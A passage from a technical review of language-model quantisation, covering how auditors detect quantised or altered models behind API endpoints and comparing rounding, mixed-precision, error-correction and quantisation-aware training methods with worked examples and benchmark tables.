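An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. Users see the text it returns but usually not the model's weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 endpoints for four Llama models with answers from the weights that Meta had released. Eleven endpoints failed a statistical test of whether the two sets of answers came from the same distribution. This is good evidence that those services differed from the released models, but not that quantisation was the reason, because watermarking the text or training the model further would also change the distribution.

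At least four things can change an endpoint's answers:

- the precision of the weights, activations and cache
- the serving software, including the part that reads the model's tool calls
- the template that wraps each message, with any instructions the provider adds
- the sampling settings, such as temperature and penalties for repeated words

An outside observer sees only the combined effect of quantisation and serving software. Software alone can matter as much as severe quantisation. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved test scores by up to 16.6 points.

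Even when nothing else has changed, some prompts reveal a 4-bit copy much better than others. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) considers a provider that secretly sends a share ε of requests to a 4-bit copy. If each answer from the copy gives it away with probability q, an auditor who accepts a risk δ of missing the switch needs about

m = ln(1/δ) / (ε · q)

requests. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 60 requests if q is 0.5 and 300 if q is 0.1. In its tests, q depended on both the model and the type of prompt. With one type of prompt, 4-bit copies of larger models were easier to detect, though a detectable change need not be a harmful one. Special test prompts have another weakness, which *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out. A dishonest provider could recognise them and send them to the original model.

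In *API-TAIL* (2026), Mei, Tian and colleagues tried to separate a swapped model from ordinary differences in settings. They run the advertised model on their own computers and calculate how surprising it finds each answer from the endpoint. For each token, they compare the surprise, −log p, with the amount the model would expect on average:

z = Σ (surprise − expected surprise) / √(Σ variance of surprise)

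They then choose the temperature that brings the sum of these scores closest to zero, which removes shifts that affect all answers alike, and count the answers with z above 3. Too many suggest that another model wrote some of them. To set the limit for this count, they generate answers from the advertised model under 16 to 19 acceptable configurations, including different penalties, a default system prompt and weights in 8 or 4 bits.

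The table shows how often audits of 200 answers raised an alarm for endpoints with unusual settings. FP4 stands for 4-bit floating-point formats such as NVFP4.

| Endpoints | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B in FP4 (three) | 0–0.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B in FP8, with the provider's own system prompt (one) | 79% | 99% |
| Gemma-4-31B in FP4 (five) | 0.4–1.3% | 2–53% |
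| Gemma-4-31B at an unstated precision, ignoring the requested temperature (one) | 0.4% | 13% |

A provider's added instructions were much easier to detect than 4-bit weights. The alarms for Gemma cannot be attributed to precision, because four of the five FP4 endpoints also did not apply the requested temperature. The fifth raised an alarm in 13.5 per cent of audits of long answers, almost the same rate as the endpoint with an unstated precision. The low alarm rates for Qwen do not show that FP4 left its answers unchanged, because the test treats 4-bit weights as acceptable.

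### Comparisons between providers

A stronger design compares several providers and includes a control model that should tolerate 4 bits. *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer* describes such an audit of GLM 5.2, which its developer, Z.AI, released in FP8 and two other providers had quantised to FP4. The control was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which DeepSeek had trained to work in FP4.

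The audit ran 30 hard mathematics problems three times each on every endpoint. Z.AI's endpoint solved 88 of 90 attempts, and the two FP4 endpoints solved 82 and 85. The FP4 answers were 6 to 7 per cent longer than Z.AI's. Five FP4 attempts reached the 65,536-token limit without a usable answer, compared with none from Z.AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. One FP4 provider listed a 32 per cent lower price for output than Z.AI, but its cost per solved problem was 11 per cent higher.

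The audit used only problems that Z.AI's endpoint had already solved in a first attempt. It could therefore catch answers that went from right to wrong, but it left out problems that only the FP4 copies might have solved, so the lower counts it found are weak evidence of lower overall accuracy. According to the same article, an FP4 version tested by chipmaker NVIDIA itself lost at most 0.81 points on any of five benchmarks and scored higher on three.

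The evidence that FP4 changed the answers is stronger. On Gao and colleagues' test, both FP4 endpoints for GLM 5.2 differed from Z.AI's, but neither FP4 endpoint for V4 Flash differed detectably from DeepSeek's. DeepInfra served both models in FP4, so a general peculiarity of its service is less likely to explain the GLM 5.2 result, though it may have used different software or settings for the two models.

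Test scores published by OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to many providers, show much larger gaps between providers. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) reproduces OpenRouter's scores of 7 September for 32 providers of one version of V4 Flash. TAU-Bench Airline tests whether a model uses tools correctly as an airline's customer service agent.

| Provider | GPQA Diamond | TAU-Bench Airline |
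|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| DeepInfra | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| AtlasCloud | 88.3% | 73.6% |
| Nebius | 75.6% | 65.3% |
| DigitalOcean | 75.3% | 58.4% |
| Sail Research | 70.8% | 75.2% |

Four-bit weights alone are unlikely to explain the largest gaps, although these scores do not establish the cause. In the earlier audit, DeepInfra and AtlasCloud both served V4 Flash in FP4 and scored within 2 points of DeepSeek on science questions. The pattern of losses also varies by provider. Sail Research lost 19 points on science questions but only 6 on tool use, while DigitalOcean lost more on tool use than on science. Faulty tool-call software could produce DigitalOcean's pattern but would not explain a large drop on science questions.

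According to *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, the provider Umans tried a version of GLM 5.2 quantised to NVFP4 for four days at the end of June, then withdrew it after users reported that its reasoning collapsed even before the context had become long. Each copy needed about 420 GB instead of 744 GB and generated more than 200 tokens per second. Umans now serves models only at the precision their developers used in the last stage of training. The account is second-hand and mentions no test that sent the same requests to both versions, so a fault in the software for the new format, rather than the quantisation itself, could have caused the complaints.

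## Trials of calibration, better rounding and mixed precision

Rounding every weight to the nearest grid point does more damage than necessary, especially at 3 bits. Other methods store the weights in about the same space and lose much less accuracy, without further training. Most of them first run sample text (calibration data) through the model to find which rounding errors will matter.

### Preserving a layer's output

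These methods share an objective, which Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, apply to one layer at a time. Let W be a weight matrix, Ŵ its quantised version and X the layer's inputs on the calibration text, with one column per token. The aim is to find the grid values that minimise the change in the layer's output:

‖WX − ŴX‖²

Round-to-nearest minimises the change in the weights, ‖W − Ŵ‖², instead. To see the difference, take one row of W with rounding errors δ. Over all tokens, its squared output errors (δᵀx)² add up to

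δᵀAδ, where A = XXᵀ

With two weights, this is

a₁₁δ₁² + a₂₂δ₂² + 2a₁₂δ₁δ₂

An error therefore matters more where the inputs are large. If the two inputs usually have the same sign, a₁₂ is positive, and errors of opposite sign partly cancel.

### GPTQ: rounding one column and adjusting the rest

GPTQ uses this cancellation. Suppose both weights are 0.4, the grid is the whole numbers, a₁₁ and a₂₂ are 1, and a₁₂ is 0.8.

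1. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0, so δ₁ = −0.4.
2. It works out which change to the second weight best makes up for this error. The answer is −(a₁₂ / a₂₂) · δ₁ = 0.32, which turns 0.4 into 0.72.
3. It rounds 0.72 to 1.

| Method | Stored weights | Squared error in the weights | Squared error in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 0 and 0 | 0.32 | 0.576 |
| GPTQ | 0 and 1 | 0.52 | 0.136 |

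GPTQ moves the weights further from their original values, but its output error is less than a quarter as large.

In a real matrix, GPTQ rounds a whole column at a time. After rounding column q, it changes the remaining weights in each row by

−(w_q − ŵ_q) / [A⁻¹]_qq · (A⁻¹)_q

where (A⁻¹)_q is column q of the inverse of A, restricted to the weights not yet rounded. Every row uses the same order of columns, so the rows can share the expensive calculations with A⁻¹. This allowed Frantar and colleagues to quantise a 175-billion-parameter model in about four hours on one chip.

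In large models, repeated updates of the inverse accumulated small arithmetic errors, which could move the remaining weights in the wrong direction. This almost certainly happened in at least a few layers of any model with more than a few billion parameters. A more stable way of computing the inverse solved the problem.

The table shows how much quantisation raised the perplexity of OPT models on Wikipedia text.

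| Model | Original | Round-to-nearest, 4 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits | GPTQ, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 14.63 | +33.54 | +0.84 | +6.34 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | +1.24 | +0.53 | +4.00 |
| OPT-13B | 10.13 | +1.19 | +0.18 | +1.48 |
| OPT-30B | 9.56 | +1.42 | +0.07 | +0.71 |
| OPT-66B | 9.34 | about +101 | +0.21 | +4.82 |
| OPT-175B | 8.34 | +2.20 | +0.03 | +0.34 |

Round-to-nearest degraded the 175B model more than the 13B model, but with GPTQ the degradation shrank as model size increased, except in OPT-66B, which seems to be defective. The rounding method can therefore reverse the apparent effect of model size.

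### AWQ and SpQR: protecting the weights that matter most

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, tested which weights most need to stay in high precision. Rounding OPT-6.7B to 3 bits raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Perplexity fell to 11.39 when the 1 per cent of weight channels with the largest activations stayed in 16 bits. Choosing the channels with the largest weights instead gave 22.37, and choosing at random gave 24.23.

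Mixing two precisions in one matrix is awkward for a chip, so AWQ protects the important channels by scaling them. It multiplies a channel's weights by s and divides its activations by s, which leaves their product unchanged before rounding. Suppose the rounding grid has a step of 0.2 and the activation is 10. Rounding changes the weight by up to 0.1, so the output changes by up to 1. With s = 2, rounding still changes the scaled weight by up to 0.1, but the activation is now 5, so the output changes by at most 0.5.

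This works until the enlarged weights stretch the grid for their neighbours. Lin and colleagues scaled the most important 1 per cent of channels by 2, which changed the step in 8.2 per cent of groups and reduced perplexity to 11.92. Scaling by 4 changed the step in 21.2 per cent of groups, and perplexity rose to 12.36. AWQ looks for a compromise by setting

s = (average size of the channel's activations)^α

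and trying values of α between 0 and 1. It keeps the value with the smallest output error. On OPT-6.7B, this matched the 11.39 that Lin and colleagues had reached by keeping channels in 16 bits. AWQ's remaining loss at 3 bits also fell with model size, from 1.70 at 1.3B to 0.21 at 30B.

SpQR does keep some weights in 16 bits, but it chooses them individually. Dettmers, Svirschevski and colleagues (2023), in *SpQR*, define a weight's sensitivity as the output error that would remain if all the other weights in its row could adjust freely. Apart from a constant factor, this is

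(w − ŵ)² / [A⁻¹]_jj

for a weight in column j. In the two-weight example, rounding the first weight causes a squared output error of 0.16, but an ideal second weight would reduce it to 0.058. A weight is sensitive if its neighbours cannot make up for its error in this way.

In some cases, 1 per cent of the weights caused more than 75 per cent of the total error. SpQR keeps about that many weights in 16 bits and ignores them when it sets the scales for the rest. It also gives each very small group of weights, typically 8 to 32, its own scale. A 16-bit scale for every 16 weights would add one bit per weight, so SpQR quantises the scales too. A 3-bit scale adds only about 0.19 bits per weight, plus some overhead. Perplexity rose by less than 1 per cent in the Llama and Falcon models that Dettmers and colleagues tested.

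### Rotation: spreading an outlier over many numbers

Methods such as QuIP, QuaRot and SpinQuant rotate the numbers before rounding them. If R is a rotation matrix, then

Wx = (WRᵀ)(Rx)

so rotating both the weights and the activations leaves the exact output unchanged. The rounding error does change, because it depends on the largest number in each group.

Take the weights 7 and 1 on a 3-bit grid with three steps on each side of zero. The scale is 7 / 3 = 2.33, so the 1 becomes 0 and the squared error is 1. A turn of 45 degrees gives

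(7 + 1) / √2 = 5.66 and (1 − 7) / √2 = −4.24

The scale falls to 1.89, and the computer reads back 5.66 and −3.77. Rotating these values back gives 6.67 and 1.33, with a squared error of only 0.22.

The effect is stronger with more dimensions. A suitable rotation spreads one outlier of size M over n numbers of size M / √n, so with 128 numbers the peak falls to about an eleventh. But a rotation can also create an outlier. For example, a 45-degree rotation changes the weights 1 and 1 into 1.41 and 0. Rotation should therefore help most where outliers are large. Within a model family, the larger models often have larger activation outliers, so they should benefit more, but this is a prediction from the mechanism rather than a measured effect of size.

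### Four rounding methods compared

Zhou and colleagues compared three of these remedies with round-to-nearest on the same tests. The first two columns of figures are medians over the six models they quantised with all four methods. The median loss for GPTQ also includes Mistral-7B.

| Method | Retention at 4 bits | Retention at 3 bits | Median loss from 4 to 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 94.7% | 50.0% | 43.7 points |
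| GPTQ | 96.5% | 82.8% | 12.7 points |
| AWQ | 91.6% | 83.1% | 10.8 points |
| SpQR | 97.4% | 91.4% | 5.9 points |

At 3 bits, AWQ and GPTQ were about level, with GPTQ keeping more in four of the six models. AWQ looks better in the last column because it had already done worse at 4 bits and so had less to lose. SpQR kept the most in all six models at 3 bits, though it uses extra storage for its 16-bit weights and small groups.

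Better rounding recovered more points in the smaller models, but they had also lost more. Replacing round-to-nearest with SpQR at 3 bits recovered 86 per cent of the loss in Qwen3-8B and 85 per cent in Qwen3-14B, and 73 per cent in Llama-2-7B and 65 per cent in Llama-2-13B. In these pairs, it recovered about the same share of the loss in the larger model as in the smaller one, or slightly less.

### The best results at 4, 3 and 2 bits

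Some newer methods fit the quantised weights over many small steps. SignRound V2 takes 200 steps to adjust the scales and choose whether to round weights up or down. OmniQuant learns where to cut off the range of the weights. AQLM replaces each small group of weights with a sum of vectors from learned tables.

Jiang, Chen and Tian (2026), in *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization*, compared these methods on six models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The figures are average accuracy on ten tests after calibration with general text. Before quantisation, the models averaged 64.3 per cent.

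| Method | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 62.7% | 55.0% | 31.4% |
| GPTQ | 63.8% | 57.6% | 30.6% |
| AWQ | 63.5% | 60.3% | 30.8% |
| OmniQuant (without one of its components) | 63.4% | 60.4% | 38.8% |
| SignRound V2 | 63.3% | 62.3% | 53.6% |
| AQLM | – | – | 59.6% |

At 4 bits, the choice of method hardly matters. AWQ did slightly better than round-to-nearest in this comparison but worse in five of the six models that Zhou and colleagues tested, so Zhou and colleagues' AWQ settings may have been poor for 4 bits. At 3 bits, SignRound V2 lost only 2 points. At 2 bits, GPTQ and AWQ fell to about the level of guessing, roughly 30 per cent on these tests, while AQLM lost less than 5 points. AQLM's tables take some extra space, but that alone cannot explain such a large gap. Models therefore need not collapse at 2 bits as they did with GPTQ.

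The same study includes one large model, Llama-3.1-70B. At 2 bits, its accuracy fell from 72.2 to 65.9 per cent with SignRound V2 and to 36.7 per cent with GPTQ. With SignRound V2, it kept about 85 per cent of its margin above chance, compared with about 69 per cent for the average of the six smaller models. The large model withstood 2 bits better than the smaller ones, but only with a method suited to that precision.

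### Which text to use for calibration

GPTQ originally used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from random web pages for calibration. Using more text seems to make little difference. *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (2026) quantised Llama-3-8B to 4 bits for weights, activations and cache, calibrating with 128 to 512 samples. Accuracy stayed between 64.7 and 65.1 per cent with Wikipedia text, and fell only modestly with web text. *TWLA* (2026), which restricts weights to three values, also found almost no benefit from more samples.

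The source of the text mattered more in the *TWLA* tests. Calibrating on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, gave consistently lower accuracy than calibrating on Wikipedia or web text. Calibrating on Wikipedia also improved perplexity on Wikipedia in particular, so comparing methods by Wikipedia perplexity can favour those calibrated on it.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether calibration text that resembles the final task helps. They added 80 documents, made from the training questions of several tests, to 128 general documents and compared the results with those from general text alone. At 2 bits, SignRound V2 gained 1.8 points on average, as did OmniQuant in the five models that had not collapsed. At 3 bits, GPTQ gained 0.2 points and AWQ gained nothing. At 4 bits, no method's score changed by more than 0.1 points.

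SignRound V2 mainly helped on tests whose training questions were in the calibration text. In five of the models, three of these tests improved by 3.9 points, while five tests without such questions improved by only 0.2. The models were probably not learning the answers, since calibration text with wrong answers marked as correct preserved 90 per cent of the average gain. The type of text seems to matter more than whether its answers are right. However, some test questions also appeared in the calibration files, and Jiang and colleagues did not measure how much this raised the scores.

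The same change of calibration text raised Llama-3.1-70B's score by 0.9 points with SignRound V2, about half the gain in the smaller models. Again, the larger model had less to recover. The new text closed 14 per cent of the 70B model's remaining gap to full precision, compared with 17 per cent in the smaller models. With GPTQ, the change raised the 70B model's score by 2.3 points, but only to 39 per cent.

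Calibration text can have a much larger effect on reasoning models. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* reports a case in which calibrating with the original model's own mathematical working instead of Wikipedia text raised accuracy from 28 to 65 per cent and shortened the average reasoning trace from 30,000 to 12,000 tokens. Its main experiments used mathematical working to calibrate every model, and traces were still longer at 3 and 4 bits.

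*Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (2025) found that compressed models did better in a given language when the calibration text was in that language rather than English. There is less evidence on the length of calibration passages, apart from the small trial of PM-KVQ for the cache.

### More bits for sensitive layers

Mixed precision spends a fixed number of bits unevenly. Removing a bit roughly quadruples the noise, so the damage from a layer with b bits is roughly

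c · 4^(−b)

where c is the layer's sensitivity. Take two layers of equal size with sensitivities of 16 and 1. With 3 bits each, the total damage is 17/64, or 0.27. With 4 bits for the sensitive layer and 2 for the other, it is 1/16 + 1/16, or 0.13, although the model is no larger. If both layers had a sensitivity of 1, the same uneven split would double the damage.

Real layers differ enough for this to be useful. *FAMPWQ* (2026) disturbed the weights of each layer in turn and found that sensitivity varied by orders of magnitude within one model. Giving more bits to the sensitive layers led to lower perplexity than 4 bits everywhere, at a comparable average. One simple rule, which *RAMP* (2026) describes, sets the bits for layer i by

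b(i) = round(average bits + α · log tr(H(i)))

where tr(H(i)) is the total curvature of the loss for that layer's weights and α is a constant. The logarithm follows from the same arithmetic.

Testing every way of allocating precision across a model's weight matrices is impossible. According to *SFMP* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B has 224 weight matrices, so even two choices of precision for each give 2²²⁴ combinations, and the 70B version, with 560 matrices, has 2⁵⁶⁰. Researchers therefore rely on estimates of sensitivity, and a bad estimate can lead to a poor allocation. *Q-Strata* (2026) reports that in mixture-of-experts models, a local estimate is enough to divide bits within a block of layers, but dividing them between blocks requires a measure of the whole model's performance.

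Treating matrices differently helps most when a few of them cause most of the damage. *OneComp* (2026) describes such a case in Llama-3-8B, which failed when every matrix was quantised to 4 bits with one scale per output channel. Varying the bit widths and group sizes according to the activations avoided the failure without raising the average above 4 bits. Using smaller groups in only 2.7 per cent of its matrices repaired Llama-3-70B for a similar reason.

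*Beyond Scalar Sensitivity* (2026) compares its own method of dividing the bits, CASA, with an earlier one, Q-Palette. CASA takes activations and interactions between layers into account. Each cell gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on six tests.

| Model | Average bits | Original | Q-Palette | CASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.25 | 4.86 / 58.6% | 5.37 / 56.1% | 5.28 / 56.9% |
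| Llama-2-7B | 3.75 | 4.86 / 58.6% | 5.14 / 57.8% | 5.05 / 56.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.25 | 5.49 / 65.0% | 7.71 / 59.8% | 6.59 / 61.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75 | 5.49 / 65.0% | 6.29 / 63.4% | 6.07 / 63.2% |

CASA had the lower perplexity in every comparison, but its accuracy was slightly lower at 3.75 bits. At 3.25 bits, it reduced perplexity by 1.12 in Llama-3-8B but by only 0.09 in Llama-2-7B. These models are almost the same size, so the gain can depend much more on how easily quantisation damages a model than on its parameter count.

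Precision can also vary within a matrix, as in SpQR. *ScaleBITS* (2026) mentions a more extreme method, PB-LLM, which stores most weights in 1 bit and up to 30 per cent in a higher precision. If 30 per cent are stored in 8 bits, the average is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.1 bits per weight, plus the storage needed to record which weights have the higher precision.

Many of the GGUF files that people run on their own computers already use mixed precision. *RAMP* uses reinforcement learning to choose how many bits to use for each layer and can save the result as a GGUF file.

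### Errors carried from one layer to the next

Choosing the rounding layer by layer ignores how later layers affect an error. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that methods should focus on errors that a task's activations expose and that persist through later layers.

Jiang and colleagues found direct evidence that the layer-by-layer error predicts accuracy poorly. They measured the error on the same general text before and after adding the task-like documents to the calibration data. With AQLM, the error rose in all six models, yet accuracy improved in five. With GPTQ, the error rose in five models and accuracy improved in three.

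*Quantization Error Propagation* (2025) changes the objective to account for inherited errors. GPTQ already computes each layer's inputs with the earlier layers quantised. Call these inputs X̂. GPTQ then tries to match WX̂, which is what the original layer would produce from the faulty inputs. The newer method, QEP, tries to match what the layer produced in the original model:

‖WX − ŴX̂‖²

Before rounding, QEP moves the weights towards the values that best achieve this. The strength of this correction ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

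Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, reviews the published results for QEP, which lowered perplexity in 53 of 60 comparisons. The other seven were all at 2 bits, where perplexity was above 1,000 with or without QEP. With 3-bit GPTQ, correcting at half strength reduced Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 10.88 to 7.90, while full strength reduced it to 8.17. Llama-2-70B's perplexity fell from 4.86 to 4.10 when one type of feed-forward matrix was left uncorrected, and to 4.77 at full strength. The best setting cut perplexity by 27 per cent in the smaller model and 16 per cent in the larger one. Guo also cites another study of the same correction, which found it "increasingly unstable in deeper layers" of larger models.

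QEP's developers claimed that their correction could never increase the final error. Guo disproves this with a chain of three multiplications. The weights are 1.4, 2 and 0.72, the input is 1, and the grid contains the whole numbers from 0 to 3.

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4 | 2 | 0.72 | 2.016 |
| Rounded separately | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
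| Rounded with full correction | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

With separate rounding, the first error lowers the output and the third raises it, so they nearly cancel. QEP moves the second layer's output back towards its original value of 2.8, which makes that layer more accurate but removes the cancellation. If the third weight were 1.1, the original output would be 3.08 and the correction would help.

This kind of failure seems rare in practice. Guo measured the overlap between inherited and new errors in models with 135 and 160 million parameters, and it was always far too small to make the correction harmful. Chen and colleagues similarly found that errors from newly rounded weights had no consistent direction relative to inherited ones. The greater danger is that the correction overfits the calibration text. On that text, a half-strength correction reduced the output error of every matrix it affected,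 but on new text it increased the error of up to 12 of the 48 matrices in Pythia-160M.

Guo also applied a similar correction to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B with 4-bit round-to-nearest quantisation. Applying it at half strength lowered perplexity in all 12 combinations of model, test text and calibration sample, for example from 12.64 to 12.32 in Qwen3-8B on Wikipedia text. Another rule set the strength for each group of matrices by its effect on the whole model's loss. In all six comparisons on Llama-3-8B, this rule did worse on new text than a simpler one based on each group's own output error. None of the strengths it chose had raised the loss on the text used to choose them, so choosing strengths by the whole model's loss does not by itself prevent overfitting.

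## Trials of further training with quantised weights

Most of the methods in the previous section match the output of one layer at a time. Training can instead adjust all the layers together to improve the model's final predictions. This training needs far more text and computation but can recover much of what simpler methods lose at 2 bits.

### Training through a rounding step

Training changes each weight according to the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Rounding makes the gradient zero, so it can't guide training. On a grid of whole numbers, for example, 0.40 and 0.41 both become 0, so changing the weight from one to the other has no effect on the loss.

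Quantisation-aware training avoids this with the straight-through estimate. The program keeps a 16-bit weight w but computes with its rounded value ŵ. When it works out the gradient, it pretends that rounding changed nothing:

∂L/∂w ≈ ∂L/∂ŵ if w is within the range of the grid, and 0 otherwise

Suppose w is 0.40, the input is 1 and the correct output is 1, with a loss of ½(ŵ − 1)². The rounded weight is 0, so the estimated gradient is 0 − 1 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.06, the update is

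w = 0.40 − 0.06 × (−1) = 0.46

This still rounds to 0, so the output does not change. A second update gives 0.52, which rounds to 1 and corrects the output. The 16-bit copy accumulates small updates until they are large enough to change the rounded weight. After training, the developer discards the 16-bit copy and keeps only the rounded weights.

The estimate can also keep a weight from settling. If the correct output were 0.7, the estimate would push w up whenever w rounded to 0 and down whenever w rounded to 1, so w would keep crossing 0.5. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) gives these biased, noisy gradients as a reason not to simulate rounding for too much of a training run.

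### What to train, and towards which target

The cheapest design leaves the quantised weights Ŵ frozen and trains two small 16-bit matrices, A and B, beside them. The layer then computes

Ŵx + B(Ax)

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an A with 32 rows and a B with 32 columns together contain 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the matrix, which adds a quarter of a bit per original weight. The gradient reaches A and B without passing through a rounding step, so this design doesn't need the straight-through estimate.

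Quantisation-aware training in the usual sense updates all the weights, using the same kind of next-token prediction loss as the original training.

Distillation also updates all the weights, but it trains the quantised model to match the original model's probabilities for every token, using the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities as the loss. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two training targets on a 49-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, using about 0.3 billion tokens.

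| Version | Loss on the text | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 0.408 | 0 |
| NVFP4, trained on the text | 0.408 | 0.311 |
| NVFP4, distilled | 0.416 | 0.004 |

Training on the text restored the original loss but produced a noticeably different model. Distillation almost reproduced the original model's probabilities, though it left the loss slightly higher.

### Recovery at 4, 3 and 2 bits

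Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) at Meta made the widest comparison of bit-widths in *ParetoQ*. They trained eight models with 125 million to 8 billion parameters, using 10 billion tokens at 3 and 4 bits and 30 billion at 2 bits and below. The table gives average accuracy on eight short common-sense tests. SpinQuant represents the methods that do not retrain the model's weights, because it was among the best of them in these tests.

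| Weights | Method | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | Original | 58.5 | 65.2 | 70.2 |
| 4 bits | SpinQuant | 56.5 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| | ParetoQ | 58.7 | 65.4 | 69.0 |
| 3 bits | SpinQuant | 51.9 | 61.0 | 66.9 |
| | ParetoQ | 57.2 | 64.5 | 68.4 |
| 2 bits | SpinQuant | 38.3 | 37.0 | 39.3 |
| | ParetoQ | 56.7 | 63.2 | 67.0 |

In the 8B model, training gained 0.1 points at 4 bits and almost 28 at 2 bits, where SpinQuant was close to guessing. Training changed the weights by 10 to 20 per cent at 3 and 4 bits, but by about 40 per cent at 2 bits and below. Liu and colleagues suggest that training compensates for rounding errors at the higher precisions but has to rebuild the model's internal representations at the lower ones. This would explain why small corrections help so little in a model whose layers have stopped working at 2 bits.

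Training also removed most of the effect of model size. At 3 bits with SpinQuant, the models kept 71, 86 and 90 per cent of their above-chance scores, from smallest to largest. After training, they kept 94, 98 and 95 per cent at 3 bits, and all three kept 91 to 93 per cent at 2 bits. Larger models may therefore have an advantage at low precision mostly when they are not trained further.

Some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than from repairing rounding errors. The 4-bit version of MobileLLM-1.5B scored 63.6 per cent, above the original's 62.7, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.8 to 11.0. Quantising with GPTQ raised perplexity only to 8.2. A fairer baseline would be the original model after the same further training.

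The choice of quantisation levels also matters. At 2 bits, the levels −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 worked better than −2, −1, 0 and 1, which include only one positive value. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports smoother training with the balanced levels. Apple used them in an on-device model of about 3 billion parameters, then added small trained matrices to recover more quality. At 2 bits, the model's MMLU score fell from 67.8 to 64.4 per cent and its score for following instructions fell from 85.1 to 82.3.

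For a larger model on its servers, Apple used only the added matrices. It first moved the most important components of the weights into them, then compressed the rest to about 3.6 bits. The MMLU score fell from 80.0 to 79.2 per cent, and the instruction-following score rose from 89.1 to 90.2. Comparing this model with the smaller one does not show an effect of size, because the two also differ in precision and method.

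### When training is worth its cost

Thirty billion tokens are about 0.2 per cent of the text that Llama-3-8B originally trained on, but more than 100,000 times as much as GPTQ uses for calibration. The developer also needs enough memory to train the 16-bit model.

Further training can be worthwhile at 2 bits. The 2-bit version of MobileLLM-1B scored 61.0 per cent, while the 4-bit version of the 600-million-parameter model scored 59.2 and took up more space. AQLM can also avoid much of the collapse at 2 bits, though it recovered less than ParetoQ. Llama-3-8B scored 74.6 per cent on five tests before quantisation. At 2 bits, it scored 35.9 with GPTQ, 64.1 with AQLM and 71.2 with ParetoQ. Liu and colleagues took the AQLM score from another paper, so differences in testing may account for some of the gap between AQLM and ParetoQ.

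Going from 4 to 2 bits also saves less time than memory on some chips. On an H100, Liu and colleagues found little speedup for models of up to 8 billion parameters, and a 1.24-fold speedup for one very large matrix.

Whether further training is worthwhile at 4 bits depends on the model and the task. In *Gemma 3 QAT Models*, Yvinec and Culliton (2025) describe about 5,000 steps of distillation that cut the rise in perplexity from quantisation by 54 per cent. Google offers the resulting 4-bit versions in sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters. In *Gemma 4 QAT models*, Google also claims that this training gives better quality than ordinary quantisation, but acknowledges that quantisation without training already preserves quality well.

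Very large models have even less lost accuracy to recover. Without further training, NVFP4 lowered the GPQA Diamond score of a 253-billion-parameter NVIDIA model from 75.7 to 74.8 per cent, and that of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 from 69.7 to 69.2 per cent, though the DeepSeek-R1 baseline was already in FP8. But Xin and colleagues' 49-billion-parameter model lost almost 14 points on hard mathematics problems, so a large model can still lose considerable accuracy when both weights and activations are in 4 bits.

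### Why distillation suits models with several stages of training

Developers usually train a reasoning model in several stages, such as imitation of worked answers followed by reinforcement learning. Someone who later trains the quantised copy on the worked answers alone can undo what the last stage taught it. Xin and colleagues found this on the 2025 AIME problems:

| Model | Tokens used for distillation | 16 bits | NVFP4 without training | Trained on text | Distilled |
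|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceReason Nemotron 7B | 0.8 billion | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B V2 | 6 billion | 71.1 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B | 0.3 billion | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 |

AceReason, which had learned mainly through reinforcement learning, lost 12.6 more points when trained on text. Distillation brought all three models to within 1.5 points of the original. These results slightly favour the trained versions, because Xin and colleagues chose the best of ten checkpoints by benchmark score. The table is also poor evidence about the effect of model size, because the 9B model, which lost little before training, had its attention layers and its first and last two layers in 16 bits.

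Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?*, found the same difference at 3 bits. When training started from round-to-nearest weights, Qwen3-4B ended 21.4 points below the original after training on worked answers and 9.3 points below after distillation. In DeepSeek's R1 version of Qwen-1.5B, which had learned by imitation, the gap between the two methods was only 2.5 points.

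They then combined several remedies in the 1.5B model, again at 3 bits. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 63.6 |
| Round-to-nearest | 10.4 |
| Round-to-nearest, then reinforcement learning | 10.8 |
| GPTQ | 52.4 |
| GPTQ, then distillation | 56.5 |
| GPTQ, then distillation and reinforcement learning | 58.5 |

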